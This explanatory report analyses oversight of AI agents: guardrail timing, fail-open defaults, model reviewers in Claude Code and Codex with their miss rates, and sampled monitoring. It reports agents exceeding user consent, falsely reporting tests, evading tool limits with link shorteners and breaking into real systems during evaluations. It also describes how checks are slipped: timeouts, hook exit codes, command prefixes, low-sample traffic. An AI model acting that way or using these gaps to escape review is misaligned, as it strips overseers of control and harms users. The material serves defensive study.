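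For example, a customer's message asks a shop's agent to cancel an order. The check takes 2 seconds and the agent takes 6, so running them at the same time cuts the wait from 8 seconds to 6. The agent cancels the order with its first tool call, after 1 second. A second later, the check finds that the message is an attempt to trick the agent, and the harness stops the run, but the order is already cancelled.

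Even a perfectly accurate check can't prevent an action that runs before the verdict. In the invented month of tool calls, a check with 80% recall flags eight of the ten harmful calls. If half of those eight run before the verdict arrives, the check prevents four and only raises an alert about the other four. A test that counts flagged calls would still give 80% recall.

### Starting before the verdict

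OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for developers who build their own agents, by default checks the user's input while the agent is running. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* calls this "optimistic execution". The SDK's *Guardrails* documentation warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check fails. Developers can change a setting so that the check finishes before the agent starts.

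A developer posting as rach (2025), in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, proposed that the agent should always wait for input checks to finish before it starts. In rach's example, an agent that works with files could delete one before the check meant to prevent deletions had finished. One of the kit's maintainers at OpenAI closed the proposal because the behaviour was intended, and later explained that it reduces latency, since the agent has already made progress by the time a request passes the check.

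This is a good trade for many products. If one request in a hundred fails a 2-second check, making everyone wait adds about 200 seconds of delay in total for each bad request stopped. That is hard to justify for a chatbot that only answers questions, and the check in OpenAI's own example just detects maths homework. For an agent that can delete files, the added delay is worthwhile.

The early start matters only for the first few seconds of a task, but an input check can miss harmful actions throughout the task. It examines only the user's input, and only for the first agent in a chain, so it can't catch a harmful action prompted by something the agent reads later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that causes the effect.

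The kit has tool checks that run before each call and can reject it. They cover functions that developers write, but not the built-in tools that run shell commands, apply file changes or control a computer. For shell commands, OpenAI suggests human approval, which pauses the run before the command executes. The developer's application can store the paused run and resume it when the person answers. Waiting this way uses little computing power, but the facts behind the request may have changed by then.

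### Text that reaches the reader first

Filters for harmful text can also run either before the text is released or alongside it. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the company's Azure service by default holds back each chunk of text until a filter has checked it. Customers can instead choose an "Asynchronous Filter", which releases text immediately and checks it in the background. If this filter finds a violation, it stops the stream, but the signal may come up to about 1,000 characters late.

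A thousand characters is enough to include a password or a home address. In Microsoft's sample of a blocked response, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter flags characters 65 to 1,056 after the service has already sent them. Microsoft recommends that applications redact flagged text, which removes it from the screen, but the user may already have read it. Microsoft also warns that its promise to defend customers against copyright claims might not cover text that the filter flags after release.

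When Microsoft introduced the filter, customers had to apply for it, and only approved customers with uses such as summarising, search and writing assistance could take this risk (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). All customers can now turn it on. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing, and recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

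AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes nearly the same arrangement for Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models. The default mode scans each chunk of a response before releasing it, while the faster, asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and blocks only what comes after a violation. The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, presumably because masking a phone number is useless once the reader has seen it.

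Both companies make the slower, safer mode the default for text, while OpenAI's kit by default starts agents with tools before their input checks finish. Tools can do more damage than text, but a careful developer can add an approval step to any dangerous tool in OpenAI's kit, whereas the filters are often the last check before text reaches a reader. OpenAI's default is therefore risky mainly for developers who assume that the input check protects their tools.

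### What cancelling a run can't undo

When a late check fails, the harness can cancel the run, which stops the agent from taking further steps but doesn't reverse the ones it has already taken. If a mail server has accepted an email, it will deliver the message whether or not the program that sent it is still running. Cancelling halfway through a task can make things worse, for instance if the agent has deleted the old copy of a file but hasn't yet written the new one.

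| What the agent did before the verdict | What anyone can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote text that nobody has seen | Discard it | The computing bill |
| Edited files under version control | Restore the old version | Usually nothing |
| Cancelled a customer's order | Place it again | A delay, or an item now out of stock |
| Made a payment | Ask for a refund | A loss if the recipient refuses |
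| Emailed private data | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient may have read or copied it |

Discarded text is the cheapest of these mistakes, but Microsoft still charges for tokens the model generated before the filter stopped it. The developer can estimate the maximum loss in advance, unlike the cost of leaked data. Refunds and repeat orders are new actions, which can themselves fail or need approval.

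The OpenAI guide recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether its effects can be reversed, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. If a tool is rated high risk, the harness can pause for a check or pass the decision to a person. The guide lists cancelling orders, issuing large refunds and making payments as actions that need human oversight, at least until developers have more confidence in the agent. An "optimistic" start fits this advice only if high-risk tools have their own blocking checks.

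The same script can prevent harm or only record it, depending on when it runs. Claude Code lets users attach scripts called hooks to points in the agent's loop. According to Anthropic, a hook that runs before a tool call can block it, but one that runs afterward can only send the agent an error message, because the tool has already run. Another kind runs after a batch of calls and can limit further damage by stopping the agent before its next step, which a review of the logs days later can't do.

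### The Meltdown precedent

Computer processors also save time by working ahead of their checks. In January 2018, security researchers disclosed Meltdown, a serious flaw in the way most Intel processors then in use, and some from other makers, did this.

A modern processor starts later instructions before earlier ones have finished, and discards the results if those instructions shouldn't have run. On the affected processors, a malicious program could request a byte that might hold part of a password from memory reserved for the operating system. The processor fetched the byte before it enforced the rule against reading it. In the interval, the program's next instruction used the byte's value to choose which of 256 places in the program's own memory to read.

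Then the processor enforced the rule and discarded both results, so the program never received the byte. But the processor had copied the chosen place into its cache, a small, fast memory, and left the copy there. The program timed a read from each of the 256 places. One place was much faster to read than the rest, and its position gave the value of the byte. By repeating this, the program could read the operating system's memory one byte at a time.

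Processors hold back early writes until they have checked that the instruction is allowed to finish. Meltdown leaked data through reads, which seemed safe to start early because the processor could discard the result. An agent's reads can leak in a similar way. Suppose an agent opens a customer's file and then loads a web page whose address includes the customer's account number. Both actions look like reading, but the website's owner now has the number, even if a late check discards everything the agent wrote. This leak is simpler to exploit than Meltdown because it doesn't require precise timing.

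Operating systems dealt with Meltdown by removing nearly all of their own memory from the address space of ordinary programs. The processor could still work ahead, but it could no longer reach secrets. The change made some programs slower. A harness could similarly let the agent start without private data, access keys or a network connection, and provide them once the check has passed.

A harness can also let the model start immediately and hold back only the first tool call that could have a lasting effect. If that call is ready after t seconds, holding it adds a delay of

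max(0, C − t).

In the shop example, the model prepares the cancellation during the first second, and the harness holds it for one more second until the check finishes. The total wait is 7 seconds, compared with 6 if nothing waits and 8 if everything does. If the check finishes before the first risky call, the protection adds no time. Deciding which calls are risky is difficult, and Meltdown is a reason not to exempt every read.

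### When no verdict arrives

A check may produce no verdict if the checking service is down, overloaded or badly configured. The harness can then let the action through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). If it fails open, a check that normally blocks actions can stop doing so without anyone deciding to turn it off.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building business agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service, which Microsoft expects to answer within a second. In Microsoft's sample exchange for developers, an agent is about to email a customer and blind-copy an obviously suspicious address, and the security service blocks the email. If that response took slightly more than a second, the agent would by default send the email anyway.

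Administrators can choose a stricter setting that blocks the tool when the security service returns an error or doesn't respond in time, according to Microsoft's setup guide for the feature, which is still in preview. But a note in the same guide says the tool runs after one second without a decision, and Microsoft's announcement of the feature said the same. Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*, which explains how to connect a CrowdStrike security service, suggests that the administrator's choice also applies to timeouts. An organisation that depends on the tool being blocked after a timeout should test this with a deliberately slow response.

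An attacker may be able to delay verdicts, for instance by flooding the security service with requests, which makes failing open a bigger problem than if late verdicts were rare and random. Browsers had the same weakness when they accepted a website's certificate because the issuer hadn't answered.

By a rough calculation, refusing a call is better than letting it through without a verdict. In the invented month, 2% of the calls that reach a reviewer are harmful. If each harmful call loses 500 minutes of work and the check would have caught 80% of them, letting a call through without a verdict loses 8 minutes on average (0.02 × 0.8 × 500). Refusing it may lose only a few seconds if the agent can try again. Refusing is harder to justify when the service is down for hours, because it stops all the work that needs a check, and frustrated users may switch the check off.

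#### Defaults that let actions through

Misconfiguration can be worse than an outage because it may last for months. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the introduction to a separate library of safety checks, gives the example of a check with an invalid model name. By default, the library treats a check that can't run as if it had found no violation. One misspelled name could therefore disable a check on every request. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although it lets the application continue without the check. Developers can choose "Fail-Secure Mode", which raises an error instead.

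Claude Code's hooks can also fail open. If a hook contacts a company's security server and the connection fails or times out, execution continues, according to Anthropic's documentation. For a hook that runs as a script on the user's computer, only exit code 2 blocks a tool call, not exit code 1, the usual failure signal on Unix-like systems. A crashing Python script normally exits with code 1, so a bug in a security check can let through the command it was meant to stop. The user still sees an error notice, and Claude Code's other permission rules still apply.

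#### Treating a timeout as a timeout

Codex's model reviewer must decide before an action crosses the sandbox boundary, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as giving up speed for security. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex distinguishes timeouts from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. OpenAI doesn't state outright that an action stays blocked if its review times out, but that is the most natural reading, because the action hasn't received the approval it needs and there would be little point in reassuring the agent about an action that had already run.

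A refusal and a timeout call for different responses. After a refusal, Codex instructs the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by a workaround. After a timeout, repeating the review may be enough. For authorised cybersecurity work, where an agent might attack the wrong computer, OpenAI says developers should make their own systems fail closed if a review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable.

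## Can a model reviewer replace the person?

A model reviewer can finish a blocking check in seconds at any hour, so an agent can wait for it without losing much time. Anthropic and OpenAI have published how their reviewers work and their reviewers' error rates, and outside researchers have since tested both companies' reviewers.

### Auto mode's three tiers

Claude Code's auto mode sorts tool calls into three tiers, and the reviewer checks only the third. According to Anthropic, the first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as file search, plus whatever the user's own rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project, which version control can undo. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and sub-agent launches.

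This arrangement assumes that dangerous actions will turn up in the third tier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 tasks from the daily work of running software, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. The agent made 253 changes, and 36.8% of them never reached the reviewer because they were edits inside the project. Auto mode did worst on tasks that involved clearing out old files, where it missed 92.9% of the changes it should have stopped. When the expected command was missing in these tasks, the agent edited the system's state files directly, which had much the same effect. In a live system, such state records are often kept on a server outside the project, where the reviewer would see an attempt to change them, so the test may overstate how many changes escape review.

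### What the reviewer may read

Anthropic's reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. The harness removes the agent's prose, so the agent can't get approval by writing that the user has already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain text that an attacker wrote to mislead the reviewer.

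Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the agent's prose and the tool results, which made it worse at catching overreach. A reviewer that saw only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The chosen combination leaves the reviewer without some of the facts it needs. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the reviewer.

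Withholding tool results from the reviewer can cause it to miss many forbidden actions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer with the same general design and ran it with nine different models. Even when the user's request stated which jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewer missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, because the command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. With the tool results added, it missed 4%. The experiment included no hostile text in what the reviewer read, so it doesn't show whether the benefit of adding tool results outweighs the risk of exposing the reviewer to such text.

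Claude Code now has a safer way to give the reviewer a few facts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness itself checks the project for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer.

### The price of a second stage

Auto mode's quick first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, the same model rereads the same material, this time with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Because everything before the final instruction is identical, the second pass can reuse most of the first one's computation.

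In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two together.

| | Harmless calls stopped (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Misses were bound to rise, or at best stay level. The second stage never sees the actions that the first one cleared, so it can't correct those misses. It can only release actions that the first stage had stopped. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of harmful actions, and the second releases a share m₂ of those the first one caught, then

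total misses = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

With m₁ at 6.6% and a total of 17%, m₂ is about 11%. Careful reasoning cleared roughly 95% of the false alarms, but also about one in nine of the overreaching actions the crude filter had caught.

In the invented month, with 490 harmless and ten harmful calls outside the sandbox, the first stage alone would wrongly stop about 42 calls and miss 0.7 harmful ones. Both stages together would wrongly stop two and miss 1.7. Adding the second stage therefore prevents 40 wrong stops but lets through one more harmful action. If a harmful action loses 500 minutes, the second stage is worthwhile only when each wrong stop loses more than 13 minutes. Anthropic says that the agent usually needs just one retry after a wrong stop.

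But the invented month has an unusually high share of harmful calls. If one reviewed call in 10,000 is harmful, the break-even time lost to a wrong stop falls to about four seconds. Wrong stops also add up, because auto mode returns to approval prompts after 20 refusals in a session. If 8.5% of harmless calls are wrongly stopped, harmless work alone would reach that limit after about 235 reviewed calls. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. Without the second stage, long sessions would keep sending approvals back to the tired person the reviewer was supposed to relieve. The second stage looks worth having for routine coding, but a team whose agent works on a live payment system might reasonably prefer the stricter verdict.

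The 17% is a rough estimate, based on nine of 52 actions, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, and people had, by definition, already caught every action they refused. Anthropic has since changed the reviewer's default model from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

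### Consent stretched too far

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push, but mistook something in the conversation for permission. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request) without mentioning overwriting shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering the new action.

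Like an "always allow" rule, the reviewer can extend a user's earlier approval to actions it didn't cover, though it does so by interpretation rather than by matching text. This goes against its instructions, which tell it to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question. Anthropic has tried rewording those instructions but hasn't found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

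### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, OpenAI's Auto-review has a separate agent answer in place of the user. Typical requests are to run a command with wider permissions, open a blocked network connection, edit files outside the permitted folders or visit a new website. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox keeps the same limits.

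Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewing agent is separate because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which puts it under pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether one action should run.

OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It reads the agent's visible messages and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up as long as it changes nothing, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This access gives the reviewer more facts but also exposes it to more text that could mislead it.

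A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, with the user's approval as context, and may refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This limits the approval about as tightly as any mechanism in either product. Codex also ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, so the agent can't keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through.

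In OpenAI's April 2026 snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of 720 requests, and the agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on synthetic cases of overreach, including unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It refused 90.3% of them. In a sample of real requests that users had approved, it approved 99.1%. Its refusals of the other 0.9% aren't necessarily mistakes, because some of those users had probably approved them without reading.

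OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overreach and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these figures don't show that OpenAI's is better. Synthetic cases tend to be easier to recognise, whereas real overreach looks like sensible problem-solving taken a step too far. Anthropic's reviewer missed far fewer of the synthetic data leaks than of the real actions.

Adversarial testers have found ways past both reviewers. But after one such exercise, Anthropic made changes that cut the miss rate on that set of attacks from 12% to 7%.

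### Limits that nobody stated

Both reviewers do much worse when the user's request is vague. Anthropic's launch note, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous, and Ji and colleagues made their 128 tasks deliberately ambiguous. Among the 160 changes that auto mode's reviewer examined, it stopped 31.9% of the legitimate ones and missed 70.3% of those that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. That share rises to 81% when edits that skipped review are included.

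Yang and colleagues ran the same tasks on versions of Claude Code and Codex from late 2026, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent with a similar reviewer. They then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Harmless stopped, original request | Harmless stopped, limits stated |
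|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the reviewers stopped legitimate actions about as readily as forbidden ones. The samples are small (24 forbidden actions for Claude Code, 84 for Codex and 35 for Qwen Code), and they give no good evidence that any of the three reviewers could tell the two apart.

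In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the test's answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that rule. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. The reviewers had no way of knowing those rules, so a miss rate of 92% mainly measures how much the requests left out.

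A stronger model couldn't supply the missing rules. When Yang and colleagues sent Codex's recorded reviews to a more capable OpenAI model, misses rose from 77 of 84 to 82. In Claude Code, switching to Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from ten of 24 to one, but the new model had declined to answer all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it receives no verdict. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

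A user who is asked to approve an agent's action knows things that aren't written down anywhere, and a model reviewer that reads only the written record can't know them. For example, someone who asks for old files to be deleted usually knows whose files they are, even if they don't say so. This advantage depends on the approval prompt showing whose files would be deleted, and on the user reading it.

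Users can provide some of that knowledge at the start. When Yang and colleagues reran the whole tasks with a sentence stating the limits, the three agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs, a far better result than any reviewer achieved. The researchers took these sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, but ordinary users will forget some.

Stating the limits still left Codex with about a fifth of its misses, and some of these were due to policy. Codex's reviewer rates an action's risk separately from how well the user authorised it. In one run, it recognised that 76 of the 84 forbidden actions had little authorisation. Of those, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always because it judged the effect to be small or reversible. A human colleague might approve a trivial overstep for the same reason,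 but here the user had explicitly forbidden these actions.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. Between May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe any harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

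Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Manual approval was worse at every severity level Anthropic checked.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious harm, and the systems flag all ten. If they also flag 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the percentages are 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if, for instance, the systems flag any session in which the reviewer blocks an action. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

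The modes were also not randomly assigned. Developers who work on live databases may well have kept to manual approval, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes, and their mistakes would be more severe under any kind of review. Session length could bias the comparison in the other direction, because auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which leaves more room for something to go wrong. And some "manual" sessions may have had few approval prompts, because many users had written broad "always allow" rules.

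The 2.4% may also be too low because a model did the grading. When the reviewer misses an action, it has typically read too much consent into what the user said. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record those actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. A sample graded by people would show whether this happened, but Anthropic reports none. The comparison is consistent with the experiment in which paid testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did, and unlike that experiment, it comes from real work. By itself, though, it is weak evidence of how large the difference is.

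### Changes since March

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026 and has since extended that default to interactive sessions on every plan and provider. The exception is organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law, whose sessions still start with manual approval. OpenAI has been more cautious with its customers. Its Codex documentation lists the user as the default reviewer and Auto-review as an option. Inside the company, Auto-review is mandatory, and OpenAI revised it in October to block attempts to disable monitoring, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

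Auto mode now has a category of actions that its reviewer should never approve, chiefly sending code or secrets to outsiders. According to Anthropic's documentation, the "hard deny" rules for these actions come first, and no request from the user can lift them. "Soft deny" rules cover other destructive actions, and either a listed exception or a specific instruction from the user can override them. The reviewer still has to recognise a leak, but for the hard category it no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which is the question it most often gets wrong.

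The new rules are easy to delete by accident. An organisation that writes its own hard-deny list has to include a short code to keep Anthropic's built-in rules. If it leaves the code out, its list replaces those rules, including the one against data leaks.

Auto mode sets aside the broadest "always allow" rules, but commands that match narrower ones can still run without going to the reviewer. To prevent this, users can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, though each check adds a short wait.

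### Whose judgement to trust

For a developer who would otherwise run an agent with no checks, or click through prompts while barely reading them, a model reviewer is an improvement. A reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions still stops a far larger share of them than the paid testers did. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, so that less depends on the reviewer.

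Comparing auto mode with careful human review is harder, because nobody has measured how good careful review is. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and sensibly advises against using it to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best display and about half a minute per decision still approved 24% of unsafe requests. But they didn't know the work, and an engineer who knows the database should do better, especially when the danger lies in something left out of the request. That knowledge is the main argument for keeping a person on such decisions.

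A team can still require a person's approval for chosen actions, such as pushing code, by adding a rule that always prompts. But the rule matches only the text of a command, so if the agent puts an extra option at the front of the push command, the decision goes to the model instead. For a firmer checkpoint, Anthropic recommends a script that inspects the full command.

Neither reviewer defends against a model that hides its aims, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. Such a model could write an approval request that looks harmless. Anthropic tuned its reviewer for overeager agents and honest mistakes, and said in March that it didn't see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. A reviewer that ignores the agent's explanations is still of some use against a deceptive model, because a forbidden action looks the same whatever reasons the agent gives. But the model would presumably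 choose actions that break no rule, and the reviewer would then need other evidence, such as monitoring of the agent's reasoning.

#### One reviewer for everyone

Human reviewers, even tired ones, make different mistakes from one another. Suppose the same harmful command comes up at 1,000 companies. If each has its own reviewer with a recall of 80%, about 800 of them stop it, and the first to notice can warn the rest. If all 1,000 rely on one model with the same recall, and it misreads this command, all of them may run it. The expected number of misses over many different commands is the same, but with a shared model, many more companies are harmed at once when a miss happens.

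This concern applies in practice because Claude Code sends its review requests to a single model by default. The agent and its reviewer may also miss the same errors. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model in both roles, and Claude Code used two models from the same family. If an agent wrongly treats a branch as its own to delete, its reviewer may be inclined to make the same mistake.

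The errors aren't perfectly uniform, however. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 forbidden actions three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. Some of its verdicts are close to random, so it is less likely to fail identically everywhere, but an agent that tries again has a better chance of getting through. A shared reviewer is also much easier to fix than human reviewers. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the attacks its testers had found, the fix could reach every user in an update, whereas no one has found a way to correct tired developers all at once. Companies that want more variety can now choose a different model as Claude Code's reviewer, though they would have to test for themselves whether it catches as much.

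## How much does sampled monitoring miss?

A model that reviews agents' actions uses computing power on each one it reads. An organisation whose agents take millions of actions can save most of that computing power by having the model read only a random sample, usually after the actions have run.

Suppose the monitor inspects a share s of actions and has recall r. It catches a given harmful action only if it draws that action and also recognises the harm, which happens with probability s × r. The chance of missing the action is 1 − sr, and the chance of missing all of k independent harmful actions is (1 − sr)ᵏ. Therefore

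chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − sr)ᵏ.

The invented month of tool calls contained ten harmful ones. With 2% sampling and 90% recall, the chance of catching at least one is about 17% (1 − 0.982¹⁰). Perfect recall would raise that only to 18%, but doubling the sample to 4% at the same recall would raise it to 31%. With 0.2% sampling and perfect recall, the agents would have to take 347 harmful actions before the monitor had an even chance of catching at least one.

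If a monitor reviews a fraction s of actions and catches a fraction r of the harmful ones it reviews, the first harmful action it catches is, on average, number 1/(sr). That is the 56th harmful action at 2% sampling and 90% recall, and the 500th at 0.2% sampling and perfect recall. Sampling can therefore stop a mistake that agents keep repeating, but only after dozens or hundreds of repetitions. It is close to useless against an act that does all its damage the first time, such as publishing a customer database.

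### Estimating how often a fault occurs

Sampling is much better at measuring common faults. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions a month, and in 1% of them the agent falsely reports running a test. A 2% sample contains 20,000 actions, including about 200 false reports. The standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 20,000), or 0.07 percentage points, so the estimated rate will usually fall between 0.86% and 1.14%. That is precise enough to show whether the fault has become more common with a new model. Sampling would also work for small workarounds if they recur. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes one, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

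Sampling is less reliable for rare faults. If one action in the million sends a customer database to a stranger, there is a 98% chance that the sample doesn't include it. Finding no such actions in the sample is also weak evidence that none happened, because even if there were 150 in the month, there would be a 5% chance of missing them all.

False alarms make rare faults even harder to measure, just as wrong refusals make an approval rate harder to interpret. If one action in 10,000 is faulty, and the monitor catches 90% of faulty actions but also flags 0.1% of sound ones, the sample of 20,000 produces about two correct flags and 20 false ones. Unless someone checks the flags, the share of actions flagged mostly reflects the monitor's own mistakes.

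### Aiming the sample at risky actions

A monitor can do far more with the same budget if a cheap test first sorts actions into risky and routine. Let q be the share of harmful actions that the test sorts as risky, and let the monitor inspect a share s₁ of risky actions and s₂ of routine ones. The chance of catching one harmful action is then

r × [q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₂].

Suppose the agents take 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the organisation can inspect 2,000. A test with 90% recall flags 5,000 actions as risky, including nine of the ten harmful ones. The chance of catching at least one harmful action depends on how the organisation divides its inspections between flagged and unflagged actions, and on how good the test is.

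| Inspections of risky and routine actions | 80% of harmful actions sorted as risky | Sorting no better than chance | All harmful actions sorted as routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (100 and 1,900) | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Mostly risky (1,800 and 200) | 95% | 17% | 1.9% |
| About half each (1,050 and 950) | 81% | 17% | 8.6% |

A good test raises the chance from 17% to 95% without extra inspections, and a useless one does no harm on average. The danger is a test that is consistently wrong. Emailing a file called report.csv to an approved auditor looks routine, so a test based on file names and recipients would put every such email in the group that the monitor almost never inspects. Using about half the inspections on routine actions gives up some of the gain, but the monitor then checks more of these emails.

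Estimating rates from a weighted sample also requires correcting for the weighting. In the "mostly risky" row, each routine action inspected represents 475 routine actions (95,000 / 200), so finding one harmful action in that group would add 475 to the estimated total. Such estimates can vary widely from month to month.

### Single actions or whole sessions

When harm depends on several steps together, a monitor that samples single actions can miss it even if one of the steps is in the sample. In the invoice example, the monitor has to see both that the agent copied raw rows into the file and that it emailed the file. If the monitor samples 2% of actions independently, the chance of it seeing both steps is 0.04% (0.02²). If it samples 2% of sessions and reads each one in full, the chance is 2%, for roughly the same amount of reading.

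Sampling whole sessions is worse than sampling individual actions when an agent repeats one obvious mistake. If an agent wrongly deletes 50 files in a session, sampling 2% of actions has a 64% chance of including at least one deletion, while sampling 2% of sessions has only a 2% chance of including that session.

Sessions also give less precise estimates, because actions in the same session tend to resemble each other. With m actions in each session and a correlation ρ between them, a sample of n actions is worth only

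n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 20,000 actions in sessions of 100, a correlation of just 0.05 reduces the effective sample to about 3,400.

A compromise is to sample single steps but read each one with the history that led to it. This is simple for agents, because the harness sends the model the earlier conversation at every step. If an agent does something harmful with 500 steps left, a 0.2% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one later step, whose history contains the harmful one. If only ten steps remain, the chance is about 2%. But the last steps, such as sending the finished report, are often the ones that matter, and by then compaction may have removed earlier evidence from the history. A monitor could cover the end of the work by always reading the final step of each session with its history.

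### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic samples its staff's use of agents and describes how in an appendix to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The blogger thezvi quotes a condensed version of the appendix in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One monitor reads only what the model writes, and another also reads the preceding prompt. The last column below assumes perfect recall.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share inspected | Harmful actions needed for an even chance of one catch |
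|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with written reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Output | All | 1 |
| Other outputs with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 14 |
| Potentially damaging tool calls from the most common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% | 3 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 347 |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 3,466 |

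This is risk-weighted sampling, and the rates are high for ordinary coding work. The monitor of prompts and outputs eventually reads about half of the text that passes through agent harnesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded commentary on the report of the same name. This is presumably in part because each sampled prompt includes the earlier conversation.

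According to the same commentary, all the cyber incidents behind the report's higher risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If so, Anthropic classed some of its most dangerous work as nearly routine. Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). During tests of hacking ability, Claude models had reached the internet through a third party's test environment and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, but does not give the sampling rate.

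Only the commentary links the 0.2% rate to the incidents, though the link is plausible. thezvi's summary confirms the rate but doesn't say it applied to the incidents. The commentary also says the rating was raised mainly because of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and it is hard to see why an outside body's test would count as Anthropic's internal traffic.

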